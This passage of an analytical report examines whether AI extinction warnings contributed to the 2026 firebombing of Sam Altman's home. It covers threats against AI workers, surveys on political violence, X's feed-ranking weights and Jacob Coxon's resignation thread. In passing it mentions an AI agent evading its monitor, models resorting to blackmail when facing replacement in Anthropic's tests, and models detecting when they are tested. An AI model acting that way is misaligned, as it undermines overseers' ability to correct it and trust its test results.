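Krishnan's accusation contains a claim about causes, which goes roughly like this:

1. Safety warnings tell people that a handful of companies may soon get everyone killed.
2. Some people believe this and conclude that violence against those companies' leaders is self-defence.
3. Moreno-Gama was one of them.
4. So without the warnings, the attack would probably not have happened.

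The evidence for the third step is decent if prosecutors have charged the right man. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) concluded from essays under his name on Substack, a newsletter platform, that fear of extinction had probably motivated him. The document in the criminal complaint discusses the same fear. These writings are the best available record of how he explained himself.

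The man's writings can't establish the fourth step, because nobody can find out what he would have done if he had never read about AI. A person experiencing psychosis may seize on whatever frightening idea is around, and in another decade it might have been nuclear war or a religious prophecy. The warnings may have influenced whom he attacked but not whether he attacked anyone, or they may have influenced both.

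Violence is also an extremely rare response to fear of AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults, or almost 200 million people, were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. One of them allegedly threw a firebomb at an executive's home. So almost all of the explanation for the attack is specific to the attacker. The warnings may still bear some blame, because an idea that pushes one person in 200 million towards murder can get someone killed.

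The second step is the attacker's bad reasoning, and people who warn about AI can say so. AI executives argue that if one company stopped, the others would carry on. If they are right, killing a chief executive would make no one safer, because his company and its rivals would keep building AI. The killing would also make it much harder for people like Elmore to get a hearing in Congress. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone therefore has a strong practical reason to oppose violence, as well as a moral one.

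Even if warnings did contribute to the attack, the people who gave them are not necessarily to blame. If a newspaper revealed that a factory was poisoning a river, and a reader then attacked the factory's owner, most people would blame the newspaper only if it had lied or had encouraged the attack. Blame for people who warn about AI should likewise depend on whether their warnings are honest and whether they encourage violence. Krishnan's post addressed neither question. American law is similarly reluctant to hold speakers responsible. Under a 1969 Supreme Court ruling, *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the state can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, and a forecast of human extinction falls far short of that standard.

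### Are threats increasing?

If warnings cause violence, threats should have increased as warnings spread in 2026. In a July *Wall Street Journal* investigation, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report a surge in violent rhetoric and in threats against people and property. San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Executives at large and small companies were reconsidering their personal security and how they talked publicly about their products.

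The *Journal* describes two incidents at Anthropic. On 15 April a man slipped into the lobby behind an employee, showed a guard an envelope with an executive's name on it, and said that someone was going to kill the executive and that he had to warn somebody. He left without violence, and police made no arrest. That month, a man who had applied for a job there under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children online.

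The *Washington Post* story also describes violence and threats against local officials. Days before the attack on Altman, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a proposed data centre. Gibson said he found a note opposing data centres under his doormat. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres.

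| April 2026 | Incident | Apparent grievance |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor | Data centres, judging by the note; police named no motive |
| 10 April | Firebomb at Altman's home | Extinction, judging by the document |
| 12 April | Gunfire near Altman's home | Probably nothing to do with AI |
| 15 April | Man in Anthropic's lobby speaks of a plot to kill an executive | Unclear |
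| During April | Online threat against the children of Anthropic's staff | A theft that the man alleged |

Only one of these five incidents is clearly related to extinction, which doesn't fit the idea that safety warnings are the main source of the threats. Five incidents are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the industry has several kinds of enemies, and that some of the people who frighten its employees have personal grievances or are unwell.

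They also can't show a trend. That would require counting threats the same way every month for several years. Otherwise a rise may only mean that companies have begun to report threats they used to ignore, which is likely after a firebombing. The count would also need a comparison with other industries, because the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024 may have increased the danger to all executives. And it would have to record what each threat was about. If extinction warnings were to blame, threats that mention extinction should have risen sharply after the alarm of September 2026, while threats about jobs and electricity bills stayed about the same.

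### What surveys about political violence can show

Researchers disagree about whether Americans are becoming more tolerant of political violence. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told the *Post* that he had tracked a growing number of Americans who tolerate violence against officials or corporations in support of their beliefs. He said he wouldn't be surprised by violence related to AI.

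Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have found a more hopeful trend in their surveys on political violence, which began in 2022. *Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025* describes high levels of support for political violence, and of willingness to take part in it, from 2022 to 2024, with differences by party. But a newer paper, announced in the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*, found that support had decreased by mid-2026. The centres' director, Garen Wintemute, says that a spiral of escalating violence "is not inevitable".

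Support for political violence fell in the same months that fear of AI spread. This is evidence against the most pessimistic predictions, but it is little evidence about the effect of safety warnings, because a national survey can't detect a change among the few people who might attack someone.

Such surveys may also overstate support for violence. In an article carried by Milwaukee Independent, public opinion researchers explain that general questions about "violence" or "force" are too open to interpretation, and that more careful questions produce lower estimates of support. *Support for Political Violence Among Americans* (McCaffree and Saide, 2025), for example, asked people whether "violence is often necessary to create social change". Someone thinking of the American Revolution or the Civil War could agree without wanting anyone to be hurt today.

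Answer scales can also inflate estimates of support for violence. A survey about "assassination culture" that Fox News covered asked more than 1,000 people about violence against prominent politicians on a scale from 0 to 6. Counting every answer above 0 as a belief that murder is partly justified would include people who chose 1 because they dislike extreme answers.

Careless respondents make rare opinions look common. Imagine a survey of 1,000 people in which 10 approve of killing executives and 100 others tick yes or no without reading the question. About 50 of the careless respondents will tick yes, so the survey will report that 6% approve, six times the true figure. A journalist who applies that 6% to the whole country will conclude that about 16 million adults approve of killing executives.

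Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026) describes a survey that avoids some of the vagueness. It asked people to name the person doing the most harm to America, and then what they would support doing to that person. Many Americans supported aggression, or even violence, against this "most hated actor". This question probably measures the danger to executives more closely, because the argument about AI focuses on a few famous men. The finding also gives safety advocates a reason to criticise companies and policies rather than particular people, although nobody has shown that this would reduce the risk.

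### Fear of technology and older extremist movements

By the autumn, extremism researchers were treating AI as a new motive for an older kind of violence. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online*, a November 2026 analysis by Jordyn Abrams for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), traces modern anti-technology extremism to Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who argued that the industrial system was beyond human control and that people were badly suited to living in it.

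Abrams distinguishes extremists whose sole aim is to destroy a technology, or industrial society itself, from members of other movements who adopt hostility to technology for their own purposes. The second group includes insurrectionary anarchists, who are usually placed on the far left, and eco-fascists, who belong to the far right. She accepts that many grievances about technology are legitimate, but argues that social media posts can draw people with such grievances towards violence, or towards extremist groups that exploit them.

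This history complicates Krishnan's account, because Kaczynski carried out his bombings between 1978 and 1995, long before AI companies warned anyone about extinction. Hatred of technology can therefore turn violent without safety warnings. Still, Kaczynski complained that industry was "beyond human control", and people who worry about superintelligence fear the same of AI. Their remedies are very different from his, since most safety advocates want testing, treaties or a pause, and many of them like technology.

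Abrams also cites a study that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. This is the most direct evidence for a link, but the association has more than one possible explanation. Fear might lead people to accept violence, or people who feel threatened by the world in general might both fear technology and approve of violence. In the second case, calmer talk about AI would change little. "Technological fear" is also much broader than fear of extinction, and expressing support for violence in a survey is very different from throwing a firebomb. The rest of Abrams's argument relies on selected examples, which show that some people go from online posts to violence but not how many.

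### Does talk of inevitable AI make people desperate?

Some researchers blame the industry's optimists instead. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), a July article in the UAE newspaper *The National*, reports the view that people can become desperate when they hear that AI will inevitably disrupt their lives and take their jobs, and that they have no say in the matter. Borchetta's "Deal with it" is a fair example of the tone, though the graduates only booed louder in response.

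This explanation is as convenient for the industry's critics as Krishnan's is for its supporters, and it deserves the same scrutiny. The accused man's writings, as prosecutors describe them, are about extinction, not jobs. Nobody has shown that threats rise after an executive predicts mass unemployment. The idea is plausible, but so far the evidence for it is no better than the evidence that warnings cause attacks.

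The two explanations have more in common than their supporters admit, since in both someone comes to believe that a disaster is coming and that nothing lawful can stop it. Executives can encourage both beliefs when they say that AI might kill everyone and that someone will build it anyway. If hopelessness is the problem, a warning should be safer when it comes with something to do, such as supporting a bill or joining a march. After the attack, PauseAI similarly argued that people who are afraid of AI need peaceful ways to act on their fear.

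The case offers only limited support for this. According to Newsday, Moreno-Gama's lawyer says he had advocated peaceful measures himself. If she and the prosecutors are both right, he knew about peaceful options and turned to violence anyway.

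## How social media feeds spread or bury a safety warning

People who cheered the April attack, people who condemned it and people who warn about extinction all post to the same few feeds. Most of these feeds use engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely each user is to like, share or answer them. A warning therefore spreads when people react to it, whether it is accurate or wildly exaggerated, and whether they are frightened by it or only want to mock it.

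### From a post to a place in the feed

X is the best-documented case, because it has published much of the code behind "For You", its default feed. The description that X (2026) released with its code in May sets out roughly these steps:

1. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, and searches the rest of X for posts like those the user has reacted to before.
2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from people the user has blocked.
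3. For each remaining post, an AI model predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Reactions that suggest annoyance, such as blocking the author, have negative weights.
5. It sorts the posts by score and shows the highest ones first.

A post's score is *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*P*ₙ, where each *P* is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action and each *w* is that action's weight. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code, the model makes about sixty predictions for each post. The system considers a few thousand posts and shows the user 35.

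X added the weights on 13 August. The Russian security journalist Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply or a quote, and 20 for copying the link to send to someone. Tapping "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, and reporting the post, −234.

X's ranking multiplies its weights by the predicted probabilities that someone will like or report a post, not by counts of actual likes and reports. Some users missed this when they divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score at all. Opponents of a safety warning therefore can't bury it simply by organising a few hundred people to report it. Antipov adds that the ranking counts a negative reaction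 only if the post reached that person through the home feed. Mass reports could still affect X's moderation systems, which work separately.

### A worked example

Suppose a user follows two researchers who post about the same test. One writes that an AI agent got around its monitor in 3 of 50 trials, and explains what we can and can't conclude from the result. The other writes that AI has escaped its guards, that your children may not live to grow up, and that nobody is stopping it. The probabilities in this illustration are invented, but the weights are the ones X published in August.

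| Action | Weight | Careful post: probability | Adds to score | Alarming post: probability | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.0200 | 3% | 0.0150 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.0100 | 2% | 0.1000 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.0050 | 1% | 0.0100 |
| Quote | 5 | 0.1% | 0.0050 | 0.5% | 0.0250 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.0400 | 0.2% | 0.0400 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.0432 | 0.2% | −0.0864 |
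| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.01% | −0.0234 |
| Score | | | 0.0368 | | 0.0802 |

The alarming post scores more than twice as high because of the replies, even though the user is less likely to like it and twice as likely to dismiss it. The formula gives "this is terrifying" and "this is idiotic" the same weight, so people who argue with a warning help to spread it.

If the alarming post had a 1% chance of getting a reply instead of 2%, its score would fall to 0.030 and the careful post would come first.

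X then multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, which would lower the alarming post to 0.060, still ahead of the careful one. But X gives a reply to an original post a weight of 20 instead of 5 when the user and the post's author follow each other. If the user and the careful researcher follow each other, the careful post scores 0.067 and ranks above the stranger's alarming post.

A warning from an unknown person can also reach readers. In the August code, X could move a new post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around 15th or 16th place in a feed to see how people react. This could help an unknown engineer who resigns and says why, but if people scroll past the post, the warning probably won't spread further.

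### How far the published code can be trusted

These weights go out of date quickly. Mick, a marketer who keeps notes on each new version of the code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by about the end of November the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had reached −55.72, after four changes since August. The Knight First Amendment Institute, writing about the formula that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, also said that platforms adjust their weights often, so a table of them is useful only while somebody updates it.

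X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and according to its notes on the code, predicted replies no longer count towards a labelled post's rank. The label would take 0.1 off the score of the alarming post in the example, putting it below zero. Mick thinks the rule is already in force but couldn't confirm it, because the last switch isn't in the public code. X has also built, but not turned on, a measure that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it got more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. X calls such posts "negativity". People may well repost a warning about extinction without wanting to "like" it, so this measure could greatly lower the scores of safety warnings.

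Elon Musk announced another change in October. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that X was developing models to better predict how long people look at a post and whether they finish reading it. X had not explained how much weight this would have relative to likes and replies. The change could benefit both long, careful explanations and gripping horror stories.

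Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) criticised an earlier release, in January, for leaving out most of what outsiders would need to examine the algorithm. The August version partly addressed this by including the model's weights and training code. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research notes that older versions openly showed special treatment of Musk's posts, whereas an AI model now selects what users see. Any favouritism in that model would be learned, so nobody could find it just by reading the code. Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. Still, no other major network has published as much.

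### Do angry posts travel further?

The best-known experiments on feeds used political posts in general, not posts about AI, so they apply to safety warnings only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for warnings that blame a person, such as a reckless billionaire or a senator beholden to the industry, and weakest for warnings that describe a technical failure.

A 2017 study by William Brady and colleagues did much to establish the idea that outrage spreads. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted words that express both emotion and moral judgement, such as "evil". Tweets got about 20% more retweets for each such word they contained. Most of the extra sharing was among people on the same political side.

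The 20% figure was a correlation. In 2021, Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn showed that Brady's model predicted sharing no better than an absurd one that counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. Moral outrage may still affect sharing, but the figure is a poor guide for anyone deciding how to word a post about AI.

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues showed Twitter users the posts that the platform's ranking algorithm had selected for them and the posts they would have seen in chronological order. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) reports that 62% of the political tweets selected by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. It also found that 46% of the algorithm's political tweets were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%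 in the chronological feed.

The political tweets that the ranking picked made users feel worse about their political opponents, and users said they didn't prefer those tweets. This makes it hard to defend the ranking as giving people what they say they want.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger, but it may have shown people more posts they already agreed with. A feed like that might rank careful safety warnings higher, but it might also show them mostly to people who are already worried.

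Replies seem to be a large part of why feeds show people posts that annoy them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users who let researchers record their feeds in September and October 2024. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but they replied to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions, yet the ranking appeared to learn more from them than from likes, and it showed people more of what had annoyed them. This happened more to Democrats, but the researchers couldn't determine why.

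Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said this was no longer true. In July the company had raised the weight on replies to friends' posts, which he said cut "ragebait" to about a tenth. Nobody outside X has checked that figure. If the old pattern survives, someone who argues with AI "doomers" will see more of their posts than someone who quietly agrees.

### Do feeds change what people think?

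Two large experiments on X tested whether a feed full of angry posts changes its readers' opinions, and the results varied with the opinion being measured.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment run without X's cooperation. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some users and up for others, and left the order unchanged for control groups.

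People who saw less of this material warmed to the other party by about two degrees on the 100-degree feeling thermometer, and people who saw more of it cooled by about the same amount. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of ordinary change in American opinion. That is a lot for one week, but two degrees is still a small shift, and it could fade after the week in which it was measured.

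The result suggests that a feed could make Republicans and Democrats dislike each other more over AI without moving them apart on AI policy. The extension would have caught the kind of post that mocks the other party's voters as dupes of the tech billionaires or as hysterical "doomers". It would have let through a plain warning about superintelligence, because such a warning isn't hostile to either party.

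The other experiment, reported in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), tested the whole ranking. It randomly assigned active American users to either the ranked feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The sample was 4,965 people, according to Graham, a communication researcher in Australia.

Users who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Their affective polarisation and party identification did not change detectably. The ranked feed showed them more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional news outlets, and it led them to follow conservative activists.

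Switching the ranking off had little effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to people following new accounts while the ranking is on and continuing to follow them afterwards. A user who switched to a chronological feed would still see posts from the activists they had followed.

Conservative politicians oppose AI regulation more often, but conservative activists on X include some admirers of Sacks and some of Bannon, so a user who moves right could still hear that AI companies are out of control. The study therefore doesn't support the conclusion that X turns its users against regulation. The loss of news outlets may matter more. If a user hears about a warning only from activists, perhaps nobody has asked the lab for its side.

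Both experiments also tested versions of the feed that X has since replaced. According to PPC Land (2026), X released the current system on 20 January 2026. It ranks posts with a model adapted from Grok, the AI built by Musk's company xAI, and may be better or worse than its predecessors in either respect.

### How readers discount a warning

A warning can reach millions of people and still fail to persuade them, often because they distrust whoever gives it. People on the right suspect an attempt at regulatory capture, in which AI companies shape regulation to benefit themselves. People on the left suspect criti-hype, criticism that promotes AI by exaggerating its power. People can make either accusation in a short post without knowing anything about AI.

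Distrust of a speaker weakens a message. In a 1951 experiment, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. The net share of students who moved towards the article's view was about 23% when they trusted the source and about 7% when they didn't.

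Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The students seemed to remember the argument but forget where it came from. If this applies to AI, an attack on an executive's motives may work well at first and less well a month later. But later studies found the effect only under some conditions, and the students in 1951 weren't reminded of Oppenheimer's motives every day, as social media users may be of an AI executive's.

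Labels let readers dismiss a warning quickly. "Doomer" covers people who want a treaty, people who want a pause, and people who only put the chance of disaster at 5%. A reader who has decided that "doomers" are cranks can dismiss all of them without finding out what each one believes. Supporters of AI safety do the same when they treat every critic as a shill for the industry. No experiment seems to have tested how the word "doomer" affects readers, though it would be cheap to show people the same warning with and without the label and compare their responses.

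On X, quoting a warning to ridicule it also helps spread it, because the August formula gives a quote ten times the weight of a like. The original author gets a bigger but less receptive audience, since other users may see the joke first.

Readers also get tired of false alarms. The best evidence for this comes from tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a worse recent record of false alarms, presumably because people there had learned to ignore the warnings. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths.

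Unlike a tornado warning, which is plainly wrong if no tornado comes within the hour, a warning that AI might one day cause a catastrophe has no deadline by which it can be proved wrong. People therefore also have no particular moment at which to take it seriously, and those who have heard it since 2023 may dismiss it because no catastrophe has happened.

Fatigue also lowers a post's ranking. In the worked example, the alarming post had a 0.2% chance of drawing a "not interested" response. If that chance rises to 0.4% for a user who has seen too many of these posts, the score falls from 0.080 to −0.006, which is enough to bury the post for that user. The score would fall further with the weights Mick reports for late November.

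### "Could" and "will"

In September, Jacob Coxon warned that the people building AI think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Davila Montenegro, a physicist who writes about science communication, accepts in the essay *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026) that Coxon's wording is conditional, but worries about what happens when others repeat the warning as a date for human extinction.

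A claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2030 depends on several others. AI has to become dangerous by then, someone has to deploy it or lose control of it, the safeguards have to fail, and the damage has to be enough to kill everybody. As Davila Montenegro points out, evidence for an early step does little to support the last one. For instance, in Anthropic's 2025 tests of 16 models, some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, but the tests were simulations that deliberately left the models few harmless options. They show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would, let alone how likely extinction is.

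Surveys don't supply a date either. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about the long-run effects of advanced AI. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Such answers from people in the field justify a good deal of concern, but they are still personal judgements.

Even readers who notice the word "could" may misunderstand it. In 2013, the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Marie Filkuková found that people use "can" for the most extreme outcome they consider possible, but listeners take it to mean that the outcome is fairly probable. If a researcher puts a risk at 5% and writes that it "could" happen, readers may think the chance is closer to 50%.

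The confusion harms the warning in two ways. Some readers panic, like the followers who wrote anxiously to Kat Tenbarge. Others treat the warning as a firm prediction and reject it as unproven, which is roughly Karl Bode's complaint about "zero evidence". If people are still here in 2030, the second group will also count it as a false alarm and find the next warning harder to believe. Someone who gave extinction a 5% chance would look as foolish to them as someone who was certain, even though a 5% chance was reason enough to worry.

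A writer can reduce the damage by giving a number, saying whose judgement it is, and explaining what would change it. But this makes the post duller, and it may reach fewer people in a feed that promotes posts with many replies.

### Different platforms, different audiences

The political makeup of a warning's audience also depends on the platform. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* found that 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats used X, whereas two years earlier Democrats were more likely to use it. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use TikTok, Reddit and Bluesky, a smaller rival of X that many people joined after Musk bought Twitter.

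Republicans and Democrats are only partly sorted onto different platforms. Millions of Democrats still use X, despite a five-point partisan gap. Bluesky leans much further left, but only about 4% of adults used it, compared with 21% for X, 26% for Reddit and 37% for TikTok. Most people who don't follow politics closely probably see AI warnings on larger, more politically mixed platforms, if they see them at all.

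How each platform works may matter as much as who uses it. Reddit users vote posts up or down within separate communities, so a warning that gets upvoted in a group for AI safety can be downvoted within minutes in a group for AI enthusiasts. TikTok mostly shows people videos from accounts they don't follow, so a newcomer's video can find an audience, but viewers have little idea who made it. Bluesky users can read posts in chronological order or pick a feed that someone else has built.

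AI researchers still do much of their public arguing on X. People on other platforms often see their warnings second-hand, as screenshots with someone else's comment added. A left-wing reader on Bluesky may first see a researcher's thread already labelled as hype, while a young TikTok user may see a thirty-second video of someone upset about it. This probably widens the differences between audiences, but no study seems to have followed the same warning across X, Reddit, TikTok and Bluesky and measured how each audience interpreted it.

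Such a study would have to separate the effects of users' age, their politics and how the feeds rank posts, because any of these could explain why Roytburg saw more approval of the April attack on Instagram and TikTok than elsewhere.

### Paid posts on both sides

Some of what people read about AI is paid advertising. In November 2025, CNBC reported that Build American AI, the sister organisation of the industry-backed political committee Leading the Future, had announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national AI law. An advertisement has to say who paid for it, but viewers learn very little from the name "Build American AI", and a non-profit of this type doesn't have to name its donors.

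Safety groups also pay for attention. The Future of Life Institute funds people who make videos and other online content about AI risk. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has sponsored YouTube creators. In 2025 the popular science channel SciShow ran an episode about losing control of AI with ControlAI's support, which it disclosed to viewers in the episode.

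The safety side can outspend the industry in elections, as it did in Alex Bores's primary. No comparable total exists for payments to creators. Charities and political non-profits report their overall spending, but usually not what they paid for a particular video, so nobody can say with confidence which side buys more posts.

American law often lets creators take money to warn about superintelligence, or about falling behind China, without disclosing the payment. The Federal Trade Commission expects people who are paid to praise a product to say so clearly, but an opinion about AI regulation usually isn't praise for a product. When the Federal Election Commission updated its rules for online political advertising in December 2022, it chose not to make influencers disclose payments from campaigns.

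A payment doesn't make an opinion false, and many of these creators held their views before anyone offered them money. But ten people who independently came to worry about AI are better evidence of a problem than ten people with the same sponsor. Hidden payments are also a risk for the side that makes them. Opponents already say that safety warnings are a paid campaign and that enthusiasm for AI is bought, and each undisclosed deal that a journalist uncovers will make honest speakers on that side easier to dismiss.

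## One warning followed through: Jacob Coxon's resignation thread

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher at Anthropic, resigned and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. By 13 September the first post had about 169 million views. Earlier resignations over AI safety drew a small fraction of those views, even though some of those who resigned were much better known.

### What he wrote and what he asked for

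In the first post, Coxon wrote that he had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Coxon made the claim about extinction in his third post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that he had heard executives and senior researchers express fear in private while sounding sensible in the press. Coxon had worked alongside these insiders and was in a good position to know what they believe, but they could all be wrong about the risk.

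*I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), goes through the later posts. In the fourth, Coxon wrote that Anthropic understands the stakes but is "locked in a race to get there first" because it thinks nobody else will act responsibly. In the fifth, he objected to a private company starting the final stage of AI development from its office chat. He made the same complaint in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, which the Greek newspaper To Vima carries, calling it "kind of insane" that this work happens on engineers' laptops in San Francisco and not in a desert bunker like the Manhattan Project.

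In his sixth post, Coxon suggested that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also urged researchers at the labs to stop telling themselves that "it's happening anyway" and to call for different conditions. In the *Journal* interview, he said no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

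Fortune (2026) criticised him for leaving too much out, and that is partly fair. He proposed a ban without explaining who would impose it, how long it would last, or what a lab would have to show before it ended. He also gave little evidence in the thread. When Axios asked him for more, he said that models now detect when people are testing them, and that this was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, people can learn little from the test about how it will behave afterwards.

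In the same interview, reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. So he is accusing Anthropic, at least, of being irresponsible by taking part in the race at all. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he had no hidden wrongdoing to report.

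### How long he worked at Anthropic

Some readers took the first post to mean that Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic. Critics soon portrayed him as a newcomer instead. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply from Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a risk consultancy, who wrote that he was surprised Coxon could be so definitive "after six weeks on the job". According to paddo, the conservative *Daily Caller* reported that Coxon had joined in July.

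Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. He also said that he left two months before his shares would have vested, and that employees have to stay six months to vest. These figures are consistent and put his arrival in early May. If he had joined in July, he would have been about four months short of vesting, not two. Nobody has published his contract, so this rests mainly on his word, but Anthropic could easily have contradicted such a specific claim.

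The three years are his time at the two companies combined. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* dates his start at OpenAI to 2023 and mentions his work on GPT-4o. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction but defended him on this point. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) suspects that the false figures came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile, and calls it absurd to describe Coxon as an entry-level employee.

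Four months is a short time to judge a company's safety work, but long enough to learn what colleagues say about human extinction. Coxon's finances are also a little more complicated than his admirers suggest. He gave up the prospect of Anthropic shares, not shares he already owned, and he still has equity in OpenAI. People who think talk of extinction raises share prices can point to that equity, but a ban on improving models would presumably make OpenAI worth less.

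### What 169 million views can show

Journalists mostly compared Coxon's thread with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the figures for both. The table also includes a post by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who publicly confirmed what Coxon had written.

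| Post | Views | Reposts | Reposts per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | | |
| Sharma, February 2026, after 48 hours | about 1 million | about 5,000 | about 5 |
| Coxon's first post, early count | 123 million | 131,400 | 1.07 |
| Coxon's first post, mid-September | 169 million | 164,000 | 0.97 |
| Hubinger's post, mid-September | 42.3 million | 9,760 | 0.23 |

Coxon's first post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's and about 170 times as many as Sharma's, but Sharma's drew roughly five times as many reposts per view as Coxon's. A post with a small audience mostly reaches people who already follow the subject and are likely to repost, whereas Coxon's reached many people who had never thought about it. The lower repost rate therefore doesn't mean that Coxon's readers cared less.

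The post got most of its views quickly. Axios counted more than 115 million on Wednesday 9 September. The post had 167 million by 12 September, when *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) embedded it, and the count almost stopped growing after that.

The most-viewed post in the thread, the first, doesn't contain the claim about extinction. When it had 123 million views, the third post had 24.1 million, about a fifth as many, so most people who scrolled past the first post probably never opened the rest. Many of them would have seen the claim in Hubinger's post instead, which quoted it and had 37.2 million views by about 10 September.

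X counts a view each time a post is displayed on a screen, so one person can produce many. About 21% of American adults, or roughly 57 million people, use X. Even if all of them had seen the first post, each would have had to see it about three times to produce 169 million views, so many of the views must have been repeats or come from other countries. The total also doesn't show who read the post, who believed it, or which party they supported.

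Another problem with the Leike comparison is that X has replaced its ranking system since 2024. Some of the 28-fold difference may come from the new system rather than from greater public interest in the warning.

### Did dismissal follow party?

Some of the first reactions from the left and right used the same word. Jon Favreau, who wrote speeches for Barack Obama, posted "Concerning!" and Bill Ackman, a billionaire investor aligned with Trump's movement, posted "Concerning." *Ex-Anthropic Researcher’s Apocalyptic Warning That AI May ‘Kill Us All’ Sends Chills* (Gilmour, 2026) collected these reactions and many others.

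Democrats mostly responded by talking about policy. Representative Ted Lieu called the thread "exhibit number 739" for passing his kill switch bill. Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive Senate candidate in Michigan, said protecting people from such risks was one of the defining political questions of the time. On the right, the podcaster Patrick Bet-David told his followers the thread was worth reading, but thought superintelligence was probably inevitable because no country would trust its enemies to stop developing it.

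Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had tried to block state AI laws in 2025, called the thread "scary as hell". But he considered a pause impossible because China would not join. If there were going to be killer robots, he said, "I'd rather they be American killer robots." Cruz and Lieu both accepted that the danger deserved attention, but they drew almost opposite conclusions about what to do.

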